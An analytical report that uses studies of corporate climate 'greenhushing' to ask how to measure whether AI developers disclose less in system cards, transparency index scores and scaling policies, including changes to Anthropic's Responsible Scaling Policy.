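In *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, Kim and Lyon (2015) compared the greenhouse gas reductions that American electric utilities reported to a voluntary government register with the utilities' actual emissions. Some utilities exaggerated their reductions, but others claimed less than they had achieved, which Kim and Lyon call brownwash, or undue modesty. Their explanation has more to do with shareholders than with campaigners. A utility may worry that its investors will see environmental spending as waste, particularly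 if its profits are poor and it has to compete for customers. If a company understates its work for this reason, softer criticism from environmentalists would not change its mind.

Kim and Lyon's utilities therefore don't fit either side's argument well. They disclosed information, but it was wrong in a way that made them look worse. Anyone who counted reports would have recorded them as open.

### Withholding praise and withholding information

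Carlos and Lewis found that shareholder resolutions made well-regarded companies quieter, while Reid and Toffel found that such resolutions made companies more forthcoming. Both can be right, because Carlos and Lewis looked at whether companies publicized an honour and Reid and Toffel looked at whether they answered questions about their emissions and plans.

The same challenge could lead a company to publicize less and disclose more. For example, shareholders of a chip maker that has won an environmental award might file a resolution about its water use. The marketing department might then take the award off the front page, because publicizing it could now attract criticism. The finance department might fill in the investors' water questionnaire for the first time, because that is the quickest way to get the resolution withdrawn. Carlos and Lewis would record the removal of the award as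 less publicity, while Reid and Toffel would record the completed questionnaire as more disclosure.

A company has more reason to stop publicizing an award than to withhold emissions figures. Nobody complains when a company doesn't mention an award, so keeping quiet about it gives critics one less thing to attack, and the company loses little beyond the publicity. Shareholders who have asked for emissions figures will complain if they don't get them, and may file the same resolution next year.

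A reader who wants to judge a company's record also loses much more when the company stops publishing figures than when it stops advertising its achievements. AMD didn't mention its membership of the index for two years, but a determined reader could still find it on a public list. If AMD had stopped publishing how much water it used, no such list would have filled the gap. Lewis's worry about imitation still applies when companies advertise less, since competitors may copy what they see advertised.

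The results might also differ because the studies found them in different kinds of companies. Silence was found among companies with strong environmental reputations, while Marquis, Toffel and Zhou found fuller disclosure among companies that did the most damage. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts this pattern for a single type of statement, so this explanation doesn't require a distinction between praise and information. If it is right, we would expect a well-regarded company to hold back its emissions figures too after a critic had embarrassed it.

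Testing that would require following well-regarded companies through a challenge and recording what happened to their figures as well as their boasts, which none of these studies does. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* comes nearest, since its disclosure score includes reporting on emissions. It found that a company's disclosure didn't reliably change with its record of controversies, which gives the rival explanation no support. But its scores are crude, and a company's controversy score seldom changes enough to make this a strong test. For now the distinction between praise and information explains the results better, mainly because Reid and Toffel found that companies disclosed more when critics attacked their neighbours, whether or not the disclosing companies were the worst polluters.

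An AI developer's safety documents contain both praise, such as a launch announcement calling a model the developer's safest yet, and information, such as a table showing how often the model helped testers with a dangerous biology question. If the developer drops the praise after outsiders find a way around the model's filters, readers lose almost nothing, and a critic of greenwashing would be pleased. If it drops the table, researchers lose information they usually can't get anywhere else. These two changes would look the same in a count of all developers' safety claims.

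The environmental findings apply less well to a table of test results than to a boast, because a bad result can draw criticism even if the developer has never boasted. The companies in Reid and Toffel's study also faced investors who could formally request information, and do so repeatedly. A developer whose shares aren't publicly traded won't face shareholder resolutions of that kind. Unless someone else asks for the missing table and notices when it doesn't arrive, leaving it out will have as few consequences for the developer as AMD's silence about its award had for AMD.

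## Whether climate pledges went quiet, and why

A company that pledges to halve its emissions by 2030 makes itself look good and gives outsiders a number to check it against. Most of the public argument about greenhushing concerns pledges like this, and much of it relies on two surveys by South Pole, the consultancy that popularized the word.

### What companies told South Pole

Many companies' climate pledges are science-based targets, which commit them to cutting emissions at the pace climate scientists think necessary. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks these targets and lists the ones it approves on a public register.

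For South Pole's *Net Zero and Beyond* (2022), the research firm Sapio surveyed people in charge of sustainability at 1,220 organizations, nearly all with more than 1,000 employees. About 72% said they had set a science-based target, and 23% did not plan to publicize it.

In South Pole's report, the 23% is a share of everyone surveyed, which would be 32% of the companies with a target. But in its press release, it is a share of the companies with a target, which would be only about 17% of everyone surveyed. The country results fit the press release better. Among companies with targets, those in Belgium were the most likely not to publicize them, at 41%, followed by the German-speaking countries at 34%, and Singapore was lowest at 16%. Since none of the other nine countries was above 34%, nearly all of them would have to be around 33% for the average to be 32%.

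South Pole did not report asking these companies for their reasons, and it wrote that the exact reasons "remain unclear". Besides fear of critics, it suggested that companies might doubt they could meet their goals, lack the skills to explain them, or consider science-based targets too ordinary now to be worth announcing. The only evidence it gave for fear was anecdotal, from heavy emitters who had told its staff they were wary of lawsuits and accusations of greenwashing.

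The next survey, reported in *Destination Zero* (Kähkönen, Hagbrink, Peacock and colleagues, 2024), did ask for reasons. In 2023, Sapio collected answers from 1,400 companies in 12 countries, all with a sustainability lead who had real authority. Of these, 44% said that communicating their climate targets had become harder. South Pole's most striking figure is that 58% were cutting back their communication, but it described that 58% in three very different ways.

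| Where South Pole gives the figure | 58% of which companies | Share of all 1,400 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Main text on communications | Those finding it harder than before | 26% |
| Press release | Those finding it as hard as before, or harder | About 39% |
| Passage on the reasons for cutting back | All companies surveyed | 58% |

The results for France count against the last row. South Pole reported that 72% of French companies found communication harder and that 82% were cutting back. These are unlikely both to be shares of all French companies, because South Pole presents the cuts as a result of the difficulty. The overall share of companies cutting back is therefore probably 26% or 39%, and the foreword's statement that a majority were doing so is probably wrong. The executive summary of *Destination Zero* gives the 58% without its denominator, so a journalist who read only the summary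 could easily repeat the mistake.

Companies that were cutting back could give more than one reason. The most common was changing regulation or stricter industry requirements (57%), followed by scrutiny from customers (45%), a lack of data to support claims (43%), media scrutiny (41%), a lack of clear guidance (41%) and scrutiny from investors (38%). If 26% of companies were cutting back, only about one company in ten both cut back and cited media scrutiny. Using the press release's base, the share would be about one in six. South Pole gave no figure for campaign groups.

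Among environmental services companies, such as recyclers and renewable energy firms, 88% said they had cut back on climate communication, compared with 72% of oil and gas companies. South Pole suggests this is because environmental services companies sell their products on environmental benefits and so have more to lose from criticism. This resembles what Carlos and Lewis found among well-regarded companies, although South Pole's figures are self-reported.

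The share of companies not planning to publicize their science-based targets fell from 23% in South Pole's 2022 survey to 18% in its later one. This was the only question South Pole reported in both years. Some of the fall may come from a change in the sample, since Belgium, the quietest country in 2022, was not in the later survey. Either way, the surveys don't show silence spreading, though South Pole called greenhushing "the new normal". They also don't cover what has happened since. South Pole had produced a report every year since 2020, but in November 2026 its website still offered the 2023/2024 edition.

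Some of the answers are also hard to believe. In 2022, 82% of respondents from oil and gas said their net-zero goals were backed by science-based targets, when the SBTi was refusing most companies in that industry. In the later survey, 37% of the companies with a net-zero target planned to reach it by 2024 or earlier, which South Pole itself considered unrealistic. A company that says nothing about a target the SBTi never approved may be avoiding a false claim.

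South Pole has a commercial reason to favour the explanation that blames scrutiny. Its *Survey finds that most companies across nearly all sectors are going quiet* (2024) describes the firm as the world's leading developer of carbon assets, with more than 900 carbon projects. Companies buy credits from projects like these partly so that they can tell customers about it, and they have less reason to buy if they expect criticism for doing so. Journalists had also criticised South Pole itself in 2023, questioning the credits from a large forest project it managed in Zimbabwe. South Pole's interest doesn't make the survey answers false, and Sapio collected them.

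Journalists introduced some errors, such as the Independent's headline about companies shelving their progress, but others came from South Pole. The Japan Times reported that all 1,200 companies in the 2022 survey had net-zero targets. South Pole had said the same in its press release, but the figure in its report was 87%.

### NewClimate's objection

The NewClimate Institute found no greenhushing in more than 70 corporate climate strategies. It objected that nobody had checked what the companies told South Pole and that the term has no agreed definition. The institute defines greenhushing as a retreat from transparent and well-supported communication, so a company that stops making a misleading claim doesn't count. Volvo Group, for example, stopped claiming that particular factories were carbon neutral and instead described its plans to invest in electric vehicles and buy low-carbon steel.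 EasyJet and Gucci also replaced offsetting and carbon-neutrality claims with targets for cutting emissions.

NewClimate could only study what companies had published, so it could notice a public strategy becoming vaguer from one year to the next, but not a target that a company had never mentioned. The companies it studied were mostly large and famous, like Nestlé and Volkswagen, and NewClimate calls the sample narrow. A medium-sized manufacturer with an unadvertised target would not have been in it.

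The two organizations also have different interests. South Pole sells carbon credits, while NewClimate criticizes companies that rely on them and campaigns for stricter rules on climate claims. Their findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. South Pole asked companies whether they were communicating less, which includes taking a "carbon neutral" logo off a bottle. A Danone manager could have truthfully told South Pole that the company had cut back its claims, and NewClimate could have counted the same decision as an improvement.

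A researcher could tell the two readings apart by taking the companies that held an approved target on the SBTi's register throughout a period and comparing old and new copies of their websites and annual reports to see which statements they withdrew. If many of them had stopped mentioning a target that was still in force, that would be greenhushing in the strict sense. If they had mostly removed claims of carbon neutrality and kept the target on display, NewClimate would be right. Neither South Pole nor NewClimate made this comparison. South Pole's respondents didn't say which statements they had dropped, and NewClimate had no independent list of what each company had to talk about.

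### Whether missing a target cost anything

The case for silence assumes that companies are harmed by making pledges. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) tested part of this by following 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020 and had reported their targets to CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's emissions from either its own operations or the energy it bought.

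| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about it | Media covered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Target disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

The study counted a target as disappeared if the company kept answering CDP's questionnaire but stopped reporting on the target before saying it had been met. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets* reported that 88 companies had met their targets and 633 had failed, the reverse of what the study found.

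Jiang and colleagues then looked for penalties for missing targets. They compared companies that missed their targets with those that met them, before and after the results came out, on share prices, shareholder resolutions, the tone of media coverage and environmental performance scores from two agencies. On average, they found no significant penalty on any measure. The one exception they report is that companies that missed easy targets got a lower score from one agency.

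Announcing the same targets, on the other hand, had raised companies' environmental scores and improved the long-term tone of their media coverage, although their share prices didn't react. The media had covered 89 companies' announcements but reported how the targets turned out for only 51 companies.

Companies gained by announcing a target and on average lost nothing measurable by missing it, which is the opposite of what the case for silence predicts. The sensible strategy would be to announce a target loudly and say little when the deadline arrived, as many companies seem to have done. Where a disappeared target had set a fixed limit on emissions, the researchers could work out that 63% of the companies would have missed it, and hiding a failure isn't greenhushing. The remaining 37% come closer to it, but some companies had let an old target lapse because they had replaced it with a more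 ambitious one.

Some companies that admitted missing their targets may have suffered for it. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that had missed their targets, and 26 of those reports admitted the failure. Journalists reported the failures of three of these 26 companies (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear) and none of the other 52. After headlines about their failures, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by about 5.8% and FedEx's by about 4.2% over roughly two weeks, relative to what the researchers expected from the wider market. Both companies faced shareholder resolutions on environmental issues the following year. Two companies are too few to show that the admissions caused any of this. But the press coverage gave companies a reason to keep quiet, since the only ones that got bad press had admitted their failures.

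The study is a limited test of the premise. With only 88 failures, a small penalty would be hard to detect. All the companies had made pledges, so the comparison can't show whether companies with targets attract more criticism than companies without them. The study also didn't count lawsuits or complaints to regulators. Campaigners usually challenge claims a company has advertised, and many of these targets may have been known only to people who read CDP questionnaires.

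Targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and at companies whose greenhouse gas emissions got more media attention, but more often in countries that required companies to disclose environmental information (34%, compared with 22% elsewhere). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure to meet a target may think it better to drop the target than to miss it. They also suggest that companies in countries without disclosure laws may report successes less reliably. These are only correlations, and countries that require disclosure differ from others in many ways.

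### How many pledges are still public

Judging by public targets, companies do not appear to have withdrawn their climate pledges in large numbers. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026), a study for the Conference Board, a business research group, found that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. In the Russell 3000, a broader index that includes many smaller companies, the share was 34% and had barely changed since 2022. The Conference Board's *84% of Big US Companies Have Climate Targets* (2026) adds that 68% of S&P 500 companies had an emissions-reduction target and 53% had a net-zero target.

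Climate targets are not disappearing from large American companies' disclosures, but some companies may still have stopped talking about them. A company can keep a target in its report after removing it from its advertising, and the count excludes companies that never disclosed their targets.

Sustainability reports have become less common. In 2025, 1,444 companies in the Russell 3000 published one, 17% fewer than a year earlier and the first fall in five years, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Färre företag publicerade hållbarhetsrapporter 2025*, a Swedish magazine's account of another Conference Board study. Most of the companies that stopped were small or medium-sized, though NextEra Energy and Charles Schwab were among them. The largest companies have mostly continued, and Sustainability Online's *Top US companies maintain sustainability reporting despite regulatory and political shifts*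 (2026) reports that leading American companies kept publishing in 2026.

Other counts disagree partly because they cover different companies. One Stop ESG's *PwC Finds 82% of Companies Hold or Accelerate Climate Targets* (2026) reports the accounting firm PwC's finding about companies that disclose, so a company that stopped disclosing would drop out of the sample. ESG Post's *Corporate climate reporting slows, but investment momentum builds, BCG survey finds* reports that, in a survey of 1,924 executives, the share of companies fully reporting their emissions fell from 10% in 2023 to 9% and then 7%. Worldwide, public targets were still increasing in 2025. Ethical Marketing News' *Global net zero commitments rise, even as U.S. federal government retreats* (2025) counts 1,245 companies with net-zero targets among the 2,000 on Forbes magazine's global list, with increases in China, India and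 Japan.

### Criticism and its rivals

The investor Tenzin Seldon (2026), in *In 2023, I wrote that the greatest threat to the climate was activists*, argues that the greatest threat is now silence. People who agree that companies have gone quiet disagree about why. The campaigner Duncan Meisel blames American politics. Greenwashing laws and missed targets are other possible causes, and each cause would probably make companies quiet about different things.

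| Possible cause | What a company would stop mentioning | Would fairer criticism help? |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners and journalists | True claims that invite a charge of hypocrisy | Probably |
| Laws against greenwashing | Claims it can't prove, and true ones that are expensive to prove | A little |
| The American campaign against ESG | Any climate goal, even a well-supported one | No |
| Missed targets | Progress figures, and then the target itself | Only if critics went easier on companies that admit failure |

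Regulation was the reason companies most often gave South Pole for cutting back, and France was one of the countries where they cut back most. Since 2023, French law has required companies that advertise a product as carbon neutral to publish its emissions and their plans for reducing them. The EU has gone further with a directive on empowering consumers for the green transition, which took effect in September 2026 and bans companies from using offsets to claim that a product is climate neutral. The proposed Green Claims Directive would have required independent checks before companies could use environmental claims, but it stalled in June 2025 when the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal.

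NewClimate expected these rules to push companies towards better claims, and a ban on offset-based neutrality claims should do that. South Pole worried that companies were treating the new rules as a ban on talking about climate. Both effects are plausible. Companies might go quiet because, if they aren't sure what counts as proof, deleting all their climate claims may seem safest.

Some Canadian companies seem to have gone quiet about climate because of a change in the law. In June 2024 Canada amended its Competition Act to require companies to support environmental claims about their business using an "internationally recognized methodology", but did not say which methods qualified. Companies risked large fines, and private groups would later be able to bring cases. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies that wanted to build a carbon capture project, removed almost everything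 from its website and social media, blaming uncertainty about the law. In 2025 Royal Bank of Canada also cited the law when it dropped its sustainable finance target and said it would not publish a ratio comparing its funding of low-carbon energy and fossil fuels. In its November 2025 budget, the government proposed removing the requirement for a recognized methodology and the right of private groups to bring greenwashing cases. It argued that the rules were leading some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts.

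Greenpeace had already complained about Pathways' advertising, and the competition authority was investigating it, so some of the material Pathways deleted may have been misleading. Royal Bank, by contrast, withheld a ratio that investors had asked for, which left them with less to judge the bank by. The Pathways case also shows why the effects of the law are hard to separate from those of criticism. Regulators often act on complaints from campaigners, and Canada's changes would have let campaigners go to the tribunal directly, so a company that says it fears the law may partly fear the campaigners who would use it.

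**The American campaign against ESG.** Republican politicians have campaigned for several years against ESG, an approach to investing that takes environmental, social and governance factors into account, and some of them object to companies having climate goals at all. Holder (2026), in *How can businesses future-proof their corporate sustainability strategies?*, describes companies that keep investing in cutting emissions but won't talk about it, for fear of retribution from politicians or customers who are sceptical about climate change. At a private discussion in London with more than a dozen sustainability executives, many named the political situation, with President Trump as its figurehead, as their biggest problem.

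In *The Era of Climate Hushing is Coming to an End. What's Next?*, Meisel (2026) blames the same backlash. Meisel founded Clean Creatives, a climate campaign group, so he has a reason to blame politicians rather than campaigners. But the timing supports him. In South Pole's 2023 data, the United States was the exception, with 56% of companies saying communication had become easier and 60% saying more about climate action. The fall in American sustainability reports came in 2025, when Trump returned to office. If campaigners' accusations of greenwashing had been the main cause of silence in America, it would probably have started earlier, since those accusations were already common by 2023.

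But the two sets of figures cover different companies. South Pole's American sample was 150 companies with a senior sustainability lead, while the companies that stopped reporting in 2025 were mostly smaller. *Miljö & Utveckling* also mentions weaker pressure from investors, greater legal risk over greenwashing, and legal threats against CDP and the SBTi. Weaker pressure from investors would mean that some companies stopped reporting because fewer investors were asking, not because critics had silenced them.

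Many companies will soon have bad news about their climate pledges. Among S&P 500 companies with a target for emissions from their own operations, 58% reported that those emissions were flat or rising between 2021 and 2025. They could still meet their targets by making most of their cuts late, but in a Conference Board poll, only 24% of sustainability executives were confident about most of their targets. Asked what might lead them to delay or adjust a target, 55% chose cost or competition for capital and 45% chose changing regulation. The growth of AI also makes targets harder to meet for some of the largest companies. Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose by 34% in 2025, and data centres were a major reason.

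Jones found that few companies had abandoned climate action outright, but many had become more selective about what they said. Progress figures could help separate silent firms with good climate records from those with poor ones, but neither the surveys nor the target counts link each company's silence to its progress.

Critics have more influence over silence about missed targets than over silence caused by politics, because they choose whether to criticize companies that admit failure or companies that drop the subject. In Jiang and colleagues' data, every missed target that reached the media belonged to a company that had admitted missing it. The admissions were also useful to other companies. After FedEx explained that it had struggled partly because there was too little sustainable aviation fuel, several news and trade articles discussed the shortage, which companies with similar targets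 needed to know about. The 320 companies whose targets disappeared provided no such information.

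## How to measure whether AI developers disclose less

Jiang and colleagues could identify climate targets that had disappeared because companies kept answering the same questionnaire. AI developers have no common questionnaire, and each decides what to include in its safety documents and when to publish them. Finding out whether they are disclosing less therefore requires comparing their new documents with their old ones or with what competitors publish.

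### What going quiet would look like

| Form | How an outsider could detect it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No document | Match each model release to a system card | An earlier card covers a minor update |
| Late document | Compare the release date with the date of the full card | A rushed launch |
| Fewer tests reported | Look in the new card for every test in the last one | Every recent model passes the old test |
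| Vaguer commitments | Compare the wording of successive scaling policies | The old rule proved unworkable |
| Deleted promises | Compare archived copies of the policy | The promise rested on a mistake |
| Findings given only to governments or auditors | Look for tests that a document mentions without results | The results would help an attacker |

Missing and late system cards are the easiest gaps in disclosure to find, but only for released models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warns that thieves could steal a model, or staff could misuse it, while the developer is using it only internally. A developer could publish a card on time for every release and still tell the public nothing about its most capable model if that model is unreleased.

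A drop in the number of tests is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer reported twelve tests in its last card, and only nine of them appear in the new one. It might have replaced two of the missing tests with harder ones because every recent model passes them. The third, on chemical weapons, has no replacement, and the developer doesn't explain why. Comparing the cards would show all three as missing, but only the third is a sign that the developer is disclosing less. Page counts are an even worse measure, because a developer can add fifty pages on a model's coding ability and leave out the one table that critics quoted.

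A developer could weaken a commitment while keeping its scaling policy, for example by changing "We will not release the model until" to "we aim to consider". One way to measure this is to have two people rate how firm each passage is without knowing which version came first.

Outsiders are least able to detect findings that a developer shares only privately. A reader may notice a redaction or a test reported without a result, but not a test that the public document never mentions. Auditors could state whether the public version leaves out anything that would change a reader's view of the risk.

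### How this differs from climate claims

System cards contain bad news as well as good, so AI developers are more tempted to stay silent than the companies in the climate studies were.

Most of the other differences favour disclosure. There are only a few leading developers, so a missing system card is much easier to notice than a missing line in one of thousands of sustainability reports. Many readers are experts who know which tests developers normally run, and they can treat a missing result as bad news, as Grossman's buyers do with a blank label. A developer's own staff also know what it found, and some of them want the public to know. But because there are so few leading developers, if one discloses less and the others copy it, a large part of the industry will be disclosing less.

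Governments could lead developers to publish more or less. They want test results, but they can get them privately, and a developer that has satisfied its government may feel less need to publish.

Developers also withhold some information for security reasons. METR accepts that openness sometimes conflicts with security, and compares dangerous abilities to newly discovered software flaws, which researchers don't announce immediately. But security can also be a convenient excuse, so one check is whether competitors publish the same kind of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that eight of 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both give security as a reason for withholding other things.

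### Three editions of Stanford's index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best-known attempt to measure AI companies' disclosure over time. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that people can build other products on. The researchers check each company's flagship model against 100 one-point items, such as whether the company discloses how much computing power it used for training. Two researchers score every item separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. Companies can then see their scores and contest them. The score measures what a company discloses, so a company with a dangerous model can still score well.

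For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, researchers searched for public information on 100 items for each of ten companies. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. For the second edition, in May 2024, they kept the same items but asked companies to write their own reports. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 of the 19 companies they contacted did so. The average score rose to 58, largely because companies published new information in their reports, on an average of 16.6 items each.

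The third edition came out in December 2025. The researchers contacted 23 companies, but only seven submitted reports. The researchers wrote reports themselves for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, and the average score fell to 41. There seems to be no 2026 edition yet, since in mid-October Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the index as being in its third edition.

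| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Average of these nine | – | 55 | 49 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Wan and colleagues also give lower 2025 scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28) in one passage, but only the figures in the table fit the published average.

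### How much of the fall is real

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies. Five companies that averaged about 63 points in 2024 left the index, and four that averaged about 21 points in 2025 joined it. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only about 6 points on average, or about 11 without IBM, which gained 31 points.

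Two of the companies that left may have started disclosing less. Microsoft and Stability AI submitted reports in 2024, but a year later Microsoft declined and Stability AI didn't reply, and neither got a score. Nvidia and Apple also declined. The researchers scored some prominent companies that hadn't taken part, such as xAI, but not the ten others that didn't submit a report.

The items changed too. In 2025, only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, while 36 were reworked versions of old items and 55 were new. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the 2023 paper that launched the project, aimed both to track whether companies were becoming more open and to revise the items as the industry changed. These aims conflict, because a change in the items can look like a change in the companies' openness.

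Some of the changes made points harder to earn. Under the old rules, a company earned a point for any clear description of several things its model could do. It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have, so a company that published the same description in both years could lose the point. Other changes made points easier to earn. A company now has to name only its five largest data sources, and it can earn points on some items by explaining that a supplier holds the information. Wan and colleagues did not rescore the 2024 reports on the 2025 items, which would have shown how much the new items raised or lowered the scores.

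Scores also depend on how the researchers gathered information. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote. That could be because they disclosed things nobody else could have found, or because more open companies are more willing to take part. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably explains part of the drop in their scores. Scores also rose by nearly 10 points on average after companies responded to first drafts. Whether a company responds can therefore change its score by more than the 6-point fall that the index is supposed to detect.

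Wan and colleagues also compared what the same companies disclosed on the nine unchanged items, which gives the clearest evidence that companies actually withdrew information. AI21 Labs had said that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models learn from), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, and Meta stopped saying how many chips it used. Mistral lost the point it had earned for publishing its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but that was because its flagship was no longer an open model.

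None of those examples concerns dangerous abilities, but two others are closer to what safety documents cover. In the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained how it detects and punishes misuse, including by warning, suspending and banning users. The card for its later o3 model had much less on enforcement. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful request that Llama 2 should refuse, but it made no similar disclosure for Llama 4 and published no technical report for it.

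Researchers can avoid the problem of changing items by applying a fixed set to old and new models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of the 2025 items to 41 releases from 17 model families. It covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so it can't detect a missing weapons test. Researchers could use the same method on system cards, though.

### Counts of policies and system cards

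The number of companies with a scaling policy has risen. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR's August 2024 review covered three. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and again in December 2025. Twenty companies have signed the safety commitments that governments and developers agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had not published a scaling policy, including Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, and notes that IBM had only summarized its existing practices.

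A company can do well on one kind of disclosure and badly on another. IBM has the highest score in the history of Stanford's index but no scaling policy, while xAI has a policy but shares the lowest score for 2025.

A count of policies also doesn't show changes to their content. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it still has a scaling policy, so the total would not change. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all among METR's twelve, had weakened earlier commitments.

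There doesn't seem to be a similar record of how long the leading developers' system cards are or how soon they appear after a release. The closest is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which compares what developers reported about their models' effects on society across successive releases by the same developers. It finds that this reporting became less frequent and less detailed, particularly on environmental impact and bias. The trends at Google and Anthropic were similar. This is a loss of information, but it doesn't show that developers reported less about dangerous abilities, since a developer may have shifted effort from measuring carbon emissions to testing for bioweapons risks.

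Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model, shows how much developers disclose when critics mostly ignore them. Models there can have a model card, which is similar to a system card but simpler. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models had one, and that half of the cards were under about 240 words. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) finds that about 65% included a safety evaluation, which was often superficial. Most of these developers have probably never had a journalist criticize their model card, so a missing safety evaluation is not in itself evidence that criticism discouraged disclosure. Each study covers a single point in time, so neither can show a trend.

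### Whether the most criticized companies went quieter

Nobody appears to have counted how much criticism each AI developer gets, so the best available comparison uses prominence as a stand-in. Nine companies have scores for both 2024 and 2025. Five of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and probably attract much more criticism than the other four (AI21 Labs, IBM, Mistral and Writer). The average score of the Forum members fell from 50 to 38, while the average of the other four stayed at about 63.

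This is what we would expect if criticism made companies disclose less, but there are reasons to doubt that explanation. The average for the less prominent companies was stable, but it combines a gain of 31 points at IBM with a loss of 37 at Mistral. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also sell mainly to other businesses, which have more reason to ask how a model was made if they are building a product on it. Losses among the prominent companies ranged from 2 points at Amazon to 29 at Meta. Anthropic lost 5, even though the researchers wrote its report.

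A low score is also a kind of public criticism, so we can compare how low and high scorers changed. Among the six companies in all three editions, the lowest scorers in 2023 were Amazon, with 12 points, and AI21 Labs, with 25. By 2025, Amazon had gained 27 points and AI21 Labs 41, while the two highest scorers, Meta and OpenAI, had lost 23 and 13. If low scores made companies disclose less, we would expect the opposite. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts something closer to this pattern, with companies that have poor reputations disclosing more and well-regarded ones disclosing less. But very high and very low scores tend to move towards the middle anyway, and six companies are too few to rule out that explanation.

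The total score is also a poor guide to safety documents, because most items concern other things, such as training data, energy use and customers. Ten of the 2025 items cover a model's risks and the developer's protections against them. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 7 out of 10 on these, behind only IBM with 9. Meta and Mistral scored 1, and xAI scored 0. On the 34 items about what goes into a model, including data and computing power, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic scored more than 3.

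Two of the developers whose safety documents critics read most closely thus publish more about risk than most of the others do. This counts against the idea that criticism has silenced them, but they might have published more without it. The researchers rewrote so many of the risk items for 2025 that these two companies' scores on them can't be compared with earlier ones.

Companies give other reasons for withholding information. Anthropic told the researchers it withheld information on 27 items to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons, such as the risk of attackers tampering with its training data. Companies that declined to take part said they weren't really AI developers, that this kind of openness didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, or that they were too busy. None of them mentioned critics, but few companies would admit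 that criticism made them disclose less.

Wan and colleagues suspect that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and fear of liability from reporting risks. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each one chooses to prioritize transparency, not to industry-wide incentives. Criticism could therefore matter, since critics usually attack particular companies.

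An annual score can't separate these causes. A better test would compare items within a single developer's documents. Suppose journalists write headlines about one result in a system card and ignore the other twenty. If the next card leaves out that result and keeps the rest, competition and lawsuits are unlikely explanations, because they would have applied to the others too. If all 21 results are still there, or if the developer has added more detail to the one in the headlines, the criticism didn't make the developer disclose less.

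## What AI developers did after they were criticized

Nobody has shown that an AI developer disclosed less because critics attacked its safety documents. Four episodes between 2023 and 2026 come close to testing this. In each, critics objected publicly, and outsiders can compare what the developer published before and after. That comparison alone can't establish the cause, so the developer's stated reason and whatever else had changed also matter.

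### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first scaling policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a certain level of ability and the matching safeguards weren't ready. Some readers on online AI safety forums complained that nobody could tell when the company would really pause, and its defenders answered that the policy stated the conditions. A more lasting complaint was that Anthropic could rewrite those conditions whenever it liked. One commenter, discussing the policy's 2026 rewrite, argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

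When Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it listed four ways it had failed to follow that version. These included finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also began requiring tests every six months instead of every three, so that its teams wouldn't have to rush. A sceptic could object that Anthropic loosened a rule it had failed to meet, but outsiders would probably never have learned of the three-day delay if Anthropic hadn't reported it.

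Version 3.0, in February 2026, changed much more. The table draws mainly on GovAI's comparison of the old and new policies.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pledge to pause, with an exception if a less careful competitor was about to reach the same level | No pledge |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels of ability ahead | Set out for the next level only |
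| Protecting models from theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Promise of a written case that Anthropic had made the risks acceptable | No such promise, though risk reports may cover some of it |
| Overall risk | No regular assessment | Risk report every three to six months |
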